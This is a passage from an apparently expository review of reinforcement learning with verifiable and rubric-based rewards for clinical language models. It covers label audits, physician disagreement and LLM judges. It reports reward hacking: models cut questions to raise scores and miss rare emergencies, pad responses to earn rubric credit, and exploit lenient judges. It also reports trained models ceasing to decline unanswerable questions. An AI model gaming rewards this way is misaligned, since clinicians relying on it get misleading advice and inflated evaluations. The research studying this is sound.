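Two cases are far too few to measure how a model handles emergencies. The untrained model solved one of them. Murphy and Saenz repeated the outcome-reward training three times, and two of the resulting models solved the same case while the third solved neither. These differences could easily be luck. On the 35 moderate-risk cases, which are better evidence, the outcome reward helped somewhat and the credit for questions helped much more.

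Asking too few questions is a different fault from padding a list of diagnoses. Padding earns more under a simple reward, but the oracle, which has the highest possible average under the outcome reward, asks twice as many questions as the trained model. Training raised the score in the easiest way available, by shortening the conversation. A single score at the end does not show which questions were useful.

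A process reward also depends on the steps taken along the way. Murphy and Saenz added credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's risk:

$$R_{\text{train}}=U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n+\lambda\sum_{t}\big(H_{t-1}-H_t\big)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the patient's risk is after the $t$th answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the credit. Repeating a question leaves $H$ unchanged, so it gets no credit. They used the credit only in training, so all the scores in the table come from the original formula.

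In the dosing task, the number of questions the model asked was sensitive to $\lambda$. A useful question reduced the entropy by about 0.33. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, that reduction adds 0.033 to the reward, just enough to offset the penalty for asking the question. The model trained with this $\lambda$ asked 2.67 questions per case, close to the oracle's 2.77. It asked 1.24 when $\lambda$ was 0.03 and 4.10 when $\lambda$ was 0.2.

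Asking roughly the right number of questions did not improve the average score, which was −0.036 after training and −0.022 before. The oracle beats the best fixed action by only 0.075 on this task, so there was little to gain. Each setting also had only one training run. Reducing uncertainty doesn't always improve a decision, because a test might distinguish between two diseases that need the same treatment.

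On the refill task, the problem occurred even though Murphy and Saenz had first used SFT to teach the model to follow common safety checks. Outcome-reward training then raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case, but its score on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Adding credit for questions raised the final high-risk score only to 0.043. For every high-risk case, at least one of 12 attempts still succeeded, so a measure like Pass@12 would not have shown the decline.

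The researchers also tested whether RLVR could repair a gap in the warm-up data. They removed 70% of the high-risk examples for the pain task, and the model then scored well on average but −0.285 on high-risk cases. Training with credit for questions raised the high-risk score to 0.092, but the share of the 14 high-risk cases that the model could solve within 12 attempts fell from 100% to 14%. The model avoided the worst mistakes more often but almost never followed the full procedure. When the researchers removed every high-risk example, the model never chose emergency treatment, so RLVR would have had no such choices to reinforce. Adding the missing cases to the warm-up data is probably a safer repair.

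These results come from one small model and a simulator with invented values that no clinical expert has validated, so they are weak evidence about real patients. The basic problem could easily arise elsewhere, though, because it only requires that emergencies are rare and that asking questions carries a penalty.

### Gains that depend on the comparison

A reported improvement can be misleading even when the trained model is fine. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many published gains from RLVR mix real improvement with differences in how researchers tested the models.

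The trained model and the starting model are often given different numbers of attempts at each question. If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, it will get at least one right answer in five attempts 83% of the time. Comparing a trained model's five attempts with the starting model's single attempt could therefore show a gain of 53 percentage points even if training had no effect.

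Tu and colleagues retested several mathematics models under matched conditions, averaging 32 separate attempts per question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.70% to 30.94%, and STILL-3-1.5B fell from 39.33% to 31.46%. But DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 50.00% to 51.56%, and another model gained 6.41 points on a different competition. On tests this small, changing the random seed and sampling settings can move a score by 3 to 5 points, so a single run is not enough to establish a modest gain.

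A weak baseline can also exaggerate the benefit of training. As the results on medical calculation showed, putting the formula in the prompt can help more than RLVR does. Without the formula, GLM-4.7 scored 36.0% on a subset of MedCalc-Bench. It scored 85.5% with the formula. Baselines that look alike may also differ. GLM-4.7's score without the formula was about 16 points lower than its predecessor, GLM-4.6V, scored on the full test. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the older model was running Python code for some questions without being told to.

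Training can also change how often a model declines to answer. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, accuracy was about the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A version trained with SFT on reasoning examples left 76 unanswered, so the change isn't specific to RLVR. DeepSeek's trained model also answered more questions, but it was also more accurate on the shared ones. In eligibility screening, a model that stops answering "insufficient information" could gain accuracy on some labels while hiding the cases where someone needs to order a test.

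The last problem is contamination, where the model saw the test questions during earlier training. Tu and colleagues showed models only the first 80% of each mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave the right final answer to 58.0% of the problems in MATH-500, an older set, but to none of those from a 2025 competition. It had probably memorized many of the older problems.

A team could try the same test on medical exam questions by removing the last fifth of each case description. The results would be harder to interpret, because a doctor can often guess the diagnosis from the first few lines. Comparing old questions with newly written ones of similar difficulty would help separate memorization from medical knowledge.

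### An audit before relying on the model

The order of these checks matters because wrong labels make every later result hard to interpret, and a test set from another hospital is no longer independent once the team has used it to improve the model.

1. Check a sample of labels. Clinicians should work out the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions without seeing the labels. If they find 10 wrong labels, the overall error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. They can then review the labels that strong models dispute. This will find more errors per hour but gives no fair estimate of the overall rate.

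2. Report results for each class, and compare them with the starting model and the SFT model under the same conditions. EHRMind's balanced accuracy on trial matching doubled under RLVR alone, even though the model had almost stopped recognizing irrelevant trials. "Not documented" should count as a class of its own. The team should also count the errors that would change a decision, since partial credit can give a high reward to a misread number that reverses a trial's conclusion.

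3. Collect enough rare, high-risk cases. If a model mishandles 5% of emergencies, a test set with two emergencies has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance takes 59 cases. The team should score the model's typical attempt on these cases, because doctors will not see the best of 12.

4. Change the inputs. For the 79-year-old woman and the anticoagulant trial, altering her name or the order of her notes should leave the verdict on her kidney function unchanged. Lowering her kidney result to below the limit should reverse it. If the result is missing, the model should answer that it lacks the information. A model that fails these tests is probably relying on something other than the criterion.

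5. Read the reasoning, including the reasoning behind correct answers. A clinician can compare each stated fact with the record and note any important finding that the model ignored. If the model asks questions, the clinician should check whether it had enough information when it acted. Very short explanations and diagnoses that recur in unrelated cases deserve a closer look, but a fluent explanation is not a reason to skip the other checks.

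6. Test the final model once on patients from another hospital or from a later date. Another hospital helps to reveal whether the model has learned local habits, and later records are less likely to have been in its training data. The team should choose the checkpoint beforehand. When Murphy and Saenz trained asking and deciding separately, one checkpoint solved both high-risk cases, but they had picked it using the test cases themselves. By the end of training, the model solved only one. If accuracy drops at the new hospital, clinicians should check a sample of its labels before anyone blames the model, because the hospital may record the same facts differently.

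## Why open-ended clinical judgement has no label to check

Auditing a label relies on a clinician being able to find the right answer by working carefully without seeing the label. On some decisions, careful clinicians reach different answers, and taking more care doesn't resolve the disagreement.

If the 79-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation does not join the trial, her own doctor faces one of these decisions in choosing how to prevent a stroke. Suppose that, besides her borderline kidney function and two falls this year, she had a badly bleeding stomach ulcer two years ago. One doctor would prescribe an established anticoagulant, with a second drug to protect her stomach. Another would refer her for a procedure that seals off the small pouch in the heart where most clots form, so that she would not have to take an anticoagulant for life. A third would send her to a falls clinic and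 decide about the anticoagulant in two months.

### Five reasons a verifier fails

**Several plans are defensible.** A label that accepted only the first doctor's plan would mark the other two wrong, and one that accepted all three would not train the model to prefer any of them. Part of the problem is missing data. A good trial comparing the procedure with the drug in people like her might rule one of them out, but it might also show that they work about equally well, in which case neither could be labelled the better choice.

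**Nobody observes the result of the plan not chosen.** Suppose a 79-year-old woman with an old bleed takes a drug to prevent stroke and has no stroke for three years. Her doctor can't know, even in principle, whether she would have had one without it, because she can't live the same three years twice. More data can help for a group of patients, since a randomized trial can estimate the average difference between two plans, but that average may not apply to her because many trials exclude people like her.

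**One patient's outcome does not reliably show whether a decision was good.** Suppose that over the next year the drug would lower her risk of a stroke from 4% to 1.5% and raise her risk of a major bleed from 2% to 5%. Whether or not she takes it, she will most likely have neither. If the reward depended on her outcome, either choice would therefore usually earn the maximum reward, and a bleed would not prove that the drug was a mistake. Keeping more records cannot remove chance from one patient's outcome. Over thousands of similar patients, chance averages out, and the problem is then collecting enough data.

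**The right choice depends on what she values.** With those risks, the drug prevents 2.5 strokes for every 100 patients and causes 3 major bleeds. If she considers a stroke $w$ times as bad as a bleed, the drug is the better choice when

$$2.5\,w > 3,\quad\text{or}\quad w > 1.2$$

A woman who dreads losing her speech might put $w$ at 5. Another, who needed months to live independently again after her last bleed, might put it at 1. The right answers for them could be opposite even if their charts were identical. Some of this is missing data that a doctor could collect by asking each patient and recording her reply. But many patients have no settled preference until they talk the decision through, and the way the doctor describes the risks can change what they prefer. In those cases, there is no earlier preference to record as a label.

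**Part of the task is deciding what the question is.** Anyone who asks "Which anticoagulant should she take?" has already assumed that she should take one. It may be more useful to ask why she keeps falling. If her blood pressure tablets make her dizzy, changing them could make an anticoagulant less dangerous. Even a perfect verifier scores answers to a question that somebody has already written, so it can reward a model for finding a better question only if the author thought of that question first.

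Saying "I don't know" is easy to check when a fact is missing, because the label can be "not available". That label doesn't help when a doctor has every fact and is still unsure. Models also handle doubt poorly when someone else has expressed it. Du, Lu and Qu (*Possible or Definite?*, 2026) tested three models on tasks such as summarizing and revising clinical documents. The 1,200 documents contained 9,184 marked expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia", and the models often kept fewer than half of them. In tests of older models, Omar et al. (2025) found that even the most accurate ones were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

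### How much doctors disagree

Doctors disagree even about questions that sound factual. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' readings had 75.3% concordance overall and 48% for borderline cases. It also cites field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, even though the manual lists criteria for the diagnosis.

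Their own analysis concerns HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Physicians had judged whether a model's response met a written criterion, for example about referring emergencies. The data include 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians passed 77% of responses, and two graders who passed 77% at random would disagree about 35% of the time, so the observed disagreement was nearly two-thirds of what chance would produce.

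Choosing better graders would not help much. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. With so few graders per case, the analysis can't separate reasoned disagreement from mistakes.

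More data might resolve some of the physicians' disagreements. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high as in conversations with no such uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so writing better questions would probably remove little of the disagreement. The physicians were also judging responses rather than choosing treatments, and two doctors can agree that a response admits uncertainty but disagree about what the patient should do.

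Physicians agree less as the task gets closer to choosing a treatment. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians marked a model's responses to 159 items, and the researchers compared each physician with a reference based on the other two. The average F1 score was 0.962 for calculations and 0.809 for recommendations. Agreement on critical errors was almost as high as on calculations, at 0.930. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' written answers were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61.

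Physicians disagree more on cases chosen because they involve a conflict of values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), the physicians' choices on such cases had a median entropy of 0.855, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. The researchers also asked twelve models to decide each case ten times. Eleven had a median entropy of zero, meaning they typically gave the same recommendation every time. One doctor might be just as consistent, so this isn't a fault in itself, but patients who all consult one model would mostly get one view instead of the range they would get from different doctors.

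*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared models with a board of specialists in liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancers. It notes that such boards' recommendations partly reflect local practice.

### Scoring a response against a spread of opinion

Medical schools have long needed to examine students on questions that divide experts. One format for this is the script concordance test, and *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write and score one. Each item describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. The examinee rates how far the fact strengthens or weakens the case for that diagnosis or treatment, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. Experts answer the same items, and the examinee's score depends on how many of them gave the same answer. In the usual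 scoring, the experts' most common answer earns 1 point, and other answers earn credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose them.

Suppose ten doctors are considering an anticoagulant for the 79-year-old woman and learn that she has just fallen again and hit her head. Five answer −1, three answer −2 and two answer 0. An examinee then gets full credit for answering −1, 0.6 for −2, 0.4 for 0 and nothing for a positive answer.

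Scores on these tests do rise with experience. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, tested 155 people and found average scores of 51.6 for medical students, 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists. This suggests the test measures something doctors learn, though that may partly be how specialists conventionally think, since other specialists provided the answers.

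McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 such questions from ten sets of exams. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of their 2025 study, the scores included:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 |
| o1-preview | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1 |

The reasoning models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They also chose the extreme answers too often, and models in general often failed to recognize when a new fact changed nothing. These models are all well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

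The models in the study differ in too many ways for their ranking to show what reinforcement learning did. RLVR may have contributed to the extreme answers, since a pass-or-fail reward gives a model no reason to be moderate. But the reasoning models had mixed results. o3 came first, while o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, calls the o1-preview result surprising.

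### Diagnosis also used to be called judgement

A sceptic could reply that people once said the same about diagnosis, which doctors considered the height of clinical judgement and which now has labels. The best example is MAI-DxO, described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in a paper in *Science* in October 2026. The system uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as the results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

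Researchers tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 very hard simulated cases based on reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

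This objection is serious and partly right. Choosing what to ask and when to stop is a large part of clinical judgement, and a stored diagnosis and an estimate of each test's cost were enough to score it. Clinical tasks that have no label today may also gain one later. A scan or a blood test can now settle many diagnoses that doctors once had to argue about.

But a patient has a disease before anyone discovers it. If the woman has a tumor, a biopsy next month can show who was right today, though it can't show that the anticoagulant was the right plan. The result also comes from cases that reached a diagnosis, which made them suitable as a test, and doctors see many patients whose symptoms are never explained. Microsoft's comparison left out teams of specialists, and the simulation could not show whether patients would do better. The company plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

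### What happened to the patient as a reward

Patient outcomes would be excellent rewards for training if hospital records showed what each treatment caused, because medicine exists to improve patients' health. Hospitals have years of records of which patients had strokes and which died, but these usually show only what happened after treatment.

Doctors don't choose treatments at random, and this creates confounding, in which another difference between the patients makes a treatment look better or worse than it is. Suppose a drug has no effect on deaths, and doctors mostly give it to patients who seem sturdy:

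| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| Frail | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 170 |

The death rate is 5% for sturdy patients and 20% for frail ones, with or without the drug. Overall, though, 8% of the patients who took it died, compared with 17% of those who didn't, because more of those who took it were sturdy. A model rewarded for matching treatments that preceded survival would learn to prescribe a useless drug. Researchers can correct for frailty if the records measure it well, but a doctor's impression that a patient "looks frail" may not be in the records.

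Delay is also an obstacle, because a trial of stroke prevention can take three years to produce results and GRPO can't update the model until every rollout has a score. If 12 rollouts propose three different plans for the woman, the hospital record contains an outcome only for the plan she received. A second model could predict the missing outcomes, but the reward would then be only a forecast. The colon cancer study by Chen and colleagues avoids generating outcomes for treatments that patients did not receive.

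Serious outcomes are also rare, so learning from them is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly stroke risk from 4% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 670 patients on each plan, even with random assignment. They would need another group of that size for each kind of patient in whom the drug might work differently. Before training began, someone would also have to decide how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke, which again depends on the patient's values.

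Outcome rewards could work better when results come quickly and often, as with insulin, where a blood sugar reading arrives within hours of a dose. The hospital still can't observe what a different dose would have done, but it can collect thousands of comparable cases and, where it is safe, randomly assign doses within a narrow range. Confounding, delay and rarity are mostly problems of missing data, and good trials reduce them. For decisions like the anticoagulant one, the model would probably do better to use trial results than to infer them from hospital records.

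### A panel's vote as the label

If no fact can show which plan is best, a team could ask a panel of experts to vote and record the majority's choice as the label. This costs less than a trial and reduces the influence of one doctor's unusual opinion. Cancer boards already make many treatment decisions by discussion, and hospitals record the result.

A majority vote is less stable than it looks when opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of all qualified doctors would give the woman the anticoagulant and 40% would not. If a team picks five of them at random, the chance that most of the five are against the drug is

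$$0.4^5+5(0.6)(0.4^4)+10(0.6^2)(0.4^3)\approx 0.32$$

Nearly a third of such panels would therefore produce the opposite label. A bigger panel would reflect the profession's opinion more reliably, but the profession can be wrong, and one hospital's doctors may share the same mistake.

The vote also loses the size of the split, since five-to-four and nine-to-nothing decisions become the same label. A model then gets the most reward by always giving the majority's choice. Using script concordance scores as the reward would not change that incentive, because the panel's most popular answer still gets the highest score.

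One way to keep the split is to ask the model what share of the panel would choose the drug. If the model answers $q$ and the true share is 0.6, a penalty equal to the squared error for a randomly chosen panel member averages

$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2$$

This is smallest when $q$ is 0.6, so an accurate estimate of the disagreement gets the best score, which a verifier can easily calculate. But the model would be learning to forecast doctors' opinions without their reasons. One doctor may have voted against the drug because of the ulcer, another because the woman is likely to forget her tablets. A weekly pill box might remove the second doctor's objection, but no one could tell that from the vote.

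Agreement with a panel can also be a poor measure of skill. In the liver and pancreatic cancer study, models matched the board's decision about 60% to 70% of the time. The board had recommended chemotherapy in 77 of its 107 decisions, so if a match means naming the same type of treatment, a program that answered "chemotherapy" for every patient would have scored 72%. The study doesn't count every mismatch as a mistake, because the board may have known things about a patient that the written summary left out.

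### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

RLVR might still improve open-ended judgement if practice on checkable tasks teaches skills that are useful elsewhere. A model that learns to read a record carefully and check its own reasoning could plausibly make better recommendations too. This is the most hopeful objection because it doesn't require a label for the woman's treatment.

Some results point that way, such as o3's first place on script concordance questions. Another comes from a different paper in *Science*, by Brodeur and colleagues, which compared an OpenAI reasoning model with two attending physicians on real emergency cases. The blogger allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the model scored 67% at triage, when information was scarce, while the physicians scored 50% to 55%. By admission, the difference was no longer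 statistically significant. The blogger also argues that the *Science* paper's other comparisons exaggerate the model's lead, because they used physicians' scores from earlier studies with different cases and graders.

A 2026 study of 21 models found almost the opposite pattern. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes models that diagnosed well with complete information but poorly without it. Medical Economics reports that, on 29 standard cases, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The two studies may differ because of their scoring, since a list can fail by leaving out one important disease even when it includes the right one. Both studies also concern diagnosis, which eventually has a label, so they provide little evidence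 about choosing between defensible treatments.

Evidence from controlled training is thinner and more mixed, so transfer to open-ended questions can happen, but a team can't count on it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues compared two models after multiple-choice training, and only one had improved at writing its own short answers. DeepSeek had to add other kinds of training to make its model good at open-ended questions.

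A fairer test would train a copy of a base model with RLVR on medical calculation and data extraction, then give both versions the same script concordance questions. It should compare their total scores and how often each version chooses an extreme answer. It should also include contested treatment cases, to see whether the trained copy still mentions the alternatives.

Skills that supply facts for a decision are the most likely to carry over. Training on data extraction might make a model more likely to pick out the woman's borderline kidney result, which affects the dose of several anticoagulants. There is no particular reason to expect that training to make the model more likely to check whether she fears a stroke more than another bleed.

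## Scoring judgement with rubrics and reference cases

A developer can reward a model for asking the 79-year-old woman whether she fears a stroke more than another bleed. Nobody can store the right treatment for her, but people can list what a good answer would include, or store what one doctor decided for a particular patient. A second language model, called the judge, usually compares the model's response with that list or decision.

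### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which a response satisfies by avoiding a particular mistake, got 0.9. The judge marks each criterion $j$ as met ($c_j=1$) or not met ($c_j=0$), and the reward is the share of the total weight $w$ that the response earned:

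$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose two responses advise the woman's doctor on preventing a stroke. Response A recommends an anticoagulant, and response B recommends the procedure that seals off the small pouch in her heart.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she fears a stroke or another bleed more | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes her kidney result into account | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
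| Mentions an alternative to the recommended plan | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Looks into why she falls | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives her risks as numbers | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids treating her falls alone as a reason to refuse an anticoagulant | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 4.6. Response A earns 2.6, for a reward of 0.57, and response B earns 3.6, for a reward of 0.78. GRPO uses these like any other rewards and makes B more likely.

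No criterion names the right treatment, so A could have matched or beaten B without changing its recommendation. Rubrics are attractive for open-ended judgement mainly because they can score a response this way. But someone had to decide that asking about her fears should carry more weight than looking into her falls, and another doctor might have reversed those weights.

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of work. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for about 20,000 medical questions, based on a reference answer to each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. In one example, a 65 kg man's blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives a total of 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer is to give about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. One essential criterion requires a dose of about 150 mEq. That criterion is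 really a label, so a doctor who would give a different first dose may lose the credit.

The same rubric contains a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If the pitfall has a positive weight and the judge applies this wording literally, a response earns credit for omitting the risks. A clinician reading the rubric would probably notice this, but few teams can have clinicians read 150,000 criteria.

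### Training on medical rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up the criteria's weights. This method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating with no rubric.

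HealthBench can also supply the training questions. In a second experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
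| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so much of the benefit came from having a good answer to compare with. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics written by the model. In a separate test, weighting essential, important and optional criteria equally did not lower the score.

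These models are small and old, but the practice has continued. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 HealthBench conversations to train newer models with up to 14 billion weights, and the other 1,000 to test them. Because the training and test conversations are scored on the same kinds of criteria, a HealthBench score from a model trained this way is weaker evidence of good medical advice than the same score from a model that never trained on the benchmark.

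### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a test, because training pushes the model toward responses that the judge scores highly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% of them and wrongly refused credit on 6.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, agreed on 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, almost always because it gave credit that the majority had refused.

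The team then trained a model against each of two judges and looked at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the whole panel rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. Training larger models produced a similar rise. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

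Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. Their gains are probably real, since the same judge scored every method, but it may have credited some responses that a stricter reader would have failed.

The judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It credited a multi-part criterion when the response met only part of it, credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Suppose response A tells the doctor to "discuss the options with her". A lenient judge might count this as asking which outcome she fears more. A's reward would then rise from 0.57 to 0.78, the same as B's, and GRPO would no longer favor B, the response that asked.

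A better judge cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred it to the untrained model, but evaluators without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward a response for including something, so a longer response has more chances to earn credit, as does a padded list of diagnoses.

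The panel members agreed with human graders in medicine and science (F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3) about as well as human graders agree with one another. This is reassuring for an occasional test, but in training, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, as is also true of wrong labels. A single judge is likely to be more consistent in its mistakes than a group of doctors.

Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They let the model see the rubric, sampled its responses, and measured how likely the model would be to write those responses without the rubric. This likelihood and the panel's scores usually stopped rising at about the same time, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

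### ResidencyRL: scoring a whole consultation

The most ambitious medical use of rubrics so far is Google's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases. Another copy of the model played the patient, in conversations of up to 60 turns. In one case, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill". She names it as lisinopril, the cause of the swelling, only if the doctor asks exactly which drug it is.

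Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each consultation on 26 scales, grouped into six scores between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$R=3\left(\tfrac{3}{9}m+\tfrac{2}{9}d+\tfrac{1}{9}(h+c+n+s)\right)-P$$

where $m$ is management, $d$ diagnosis, $h$ history-taking, $c$ communication, $n$ the written notes and $s$ style. $P$ is a penalty of up to 3. Inventing clinical information cost 2, and recommending something dangerous for that patient cost 3, so an otherwise perfect consultation with one dangerous recommendation scored 0. Conversations of more than 30 turns also lost points, because the model otherwise asked about every possible symptom.

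In 200 new cases where patients hid or played down their symptoms, the model missed a warning sign in 31.5%, down from 45.5%, and missed a critical question in 43.5%, down from 65.5%. It still underestimated urgency in about 4% of cases. These figures come from the rubric the model trained on, so they mainly show that it learned what the judge rewards.

A comparison by doctors is more convincing. They read pairs of consultations for 97 cases without knowing which model had produced each one, and preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred it in 42.3% and saw no difference in 54.6%. This is good evidence that rubric training can improve a consultation in ways doctors recognize, although the patients were simulated and the trained model was compared with the untrained one, not with a doctor. On two outside tests of diagnosis, accuracy rose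 from 81.4% to 85.6% and from 53.5% to 60.0%, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Invented patients also make scoring easier. The case writer chooses the diagnosis, so the judge has a stored answer to compare with the model's. A real patient's diagnosis may come late or not at all.

### Checking claims and medical concepts

A narrower reward can be easier to trust. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o split each conversation, and later each note, into short factual claims. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that appear in the note. The reward is 10 times the F1 score of precision and recall.

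If a conversation contains 20 claims and a note makes 15 claims, of which 14 are correct, precision is 0.93, recall is 0.70 and the reward is 8.0. If the patient's penicillin allergy and her dog's name both count as claims, the reward is the same whichever one the note leaves out.

Training raised the F1 score from 0.73 to 0.78 on new conversations from the same collection, and from 0.75 to 0.79 on a different collection. About 30% of the conversations' claims were still missing from the notes. Jhaveri and colleagues call the reward deterministic, but GPT-4o extracts and checks the claims and can make mistakes at either step. A person can still settle any dispute by reading the conversation.

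*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) replaced part of the judge with a program. The program uses the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large medical vocabulary that has the same code for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" but different codes for heparin and warfarin. It finds the codes in the model's answer and in the reference answer, then calculates the F1 score of the overlap. In tests, 78% of the codes it assigned were correct, and it found 67% of those it should have found.

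The overlap ignores how the concepts relate. "Give heparin, not warfarin" and "give warfarin, not heparin" would get the same score because they contain the same drugs. Tanna and Jindal therefore gave the overlap only 30% of the reward. A small judge model supplied 60%, and a penalty for padding and repetition supplied the rest.

The formula for the judge's part of the reward depends only on how certain the judge is, so a judge that is sure an answer deserves 0 out of 5 would give it full reward. Tanna and Jindal describe the formula as favoring high scores, so their code may differ from it.

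On MedQA questions without answer options, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) reached an exact-match accuracy of 68.0% after SFT and 70.0% after reinforcement learning with the combined reward, a difference that could easily be chance. A measure that gives credit for partly matching words improved more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.202. Rewarding overlap alone, without the judge, gave only 59.2% exact matches. On Qwen2.5-7B, every attempt at training with the combined reward collapsed, while SFT reached 77.5%, higher than any of the reinforcement learning runs. A team with a good 7-billion-weight model and reference answers would have done better to stop at SFT.

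*Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also combined several rewards, using rules to score whether an answer was accurate, faithful and comprehensive, with no human annotation. On three benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning was more truthful and complete than that of a model trained with ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy still improved. A clinician would have to check whether the rules miss errors that matter, since an answer can be faithful to the record and still recommend a poor treatment.

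### An oncologist's plan as the reference

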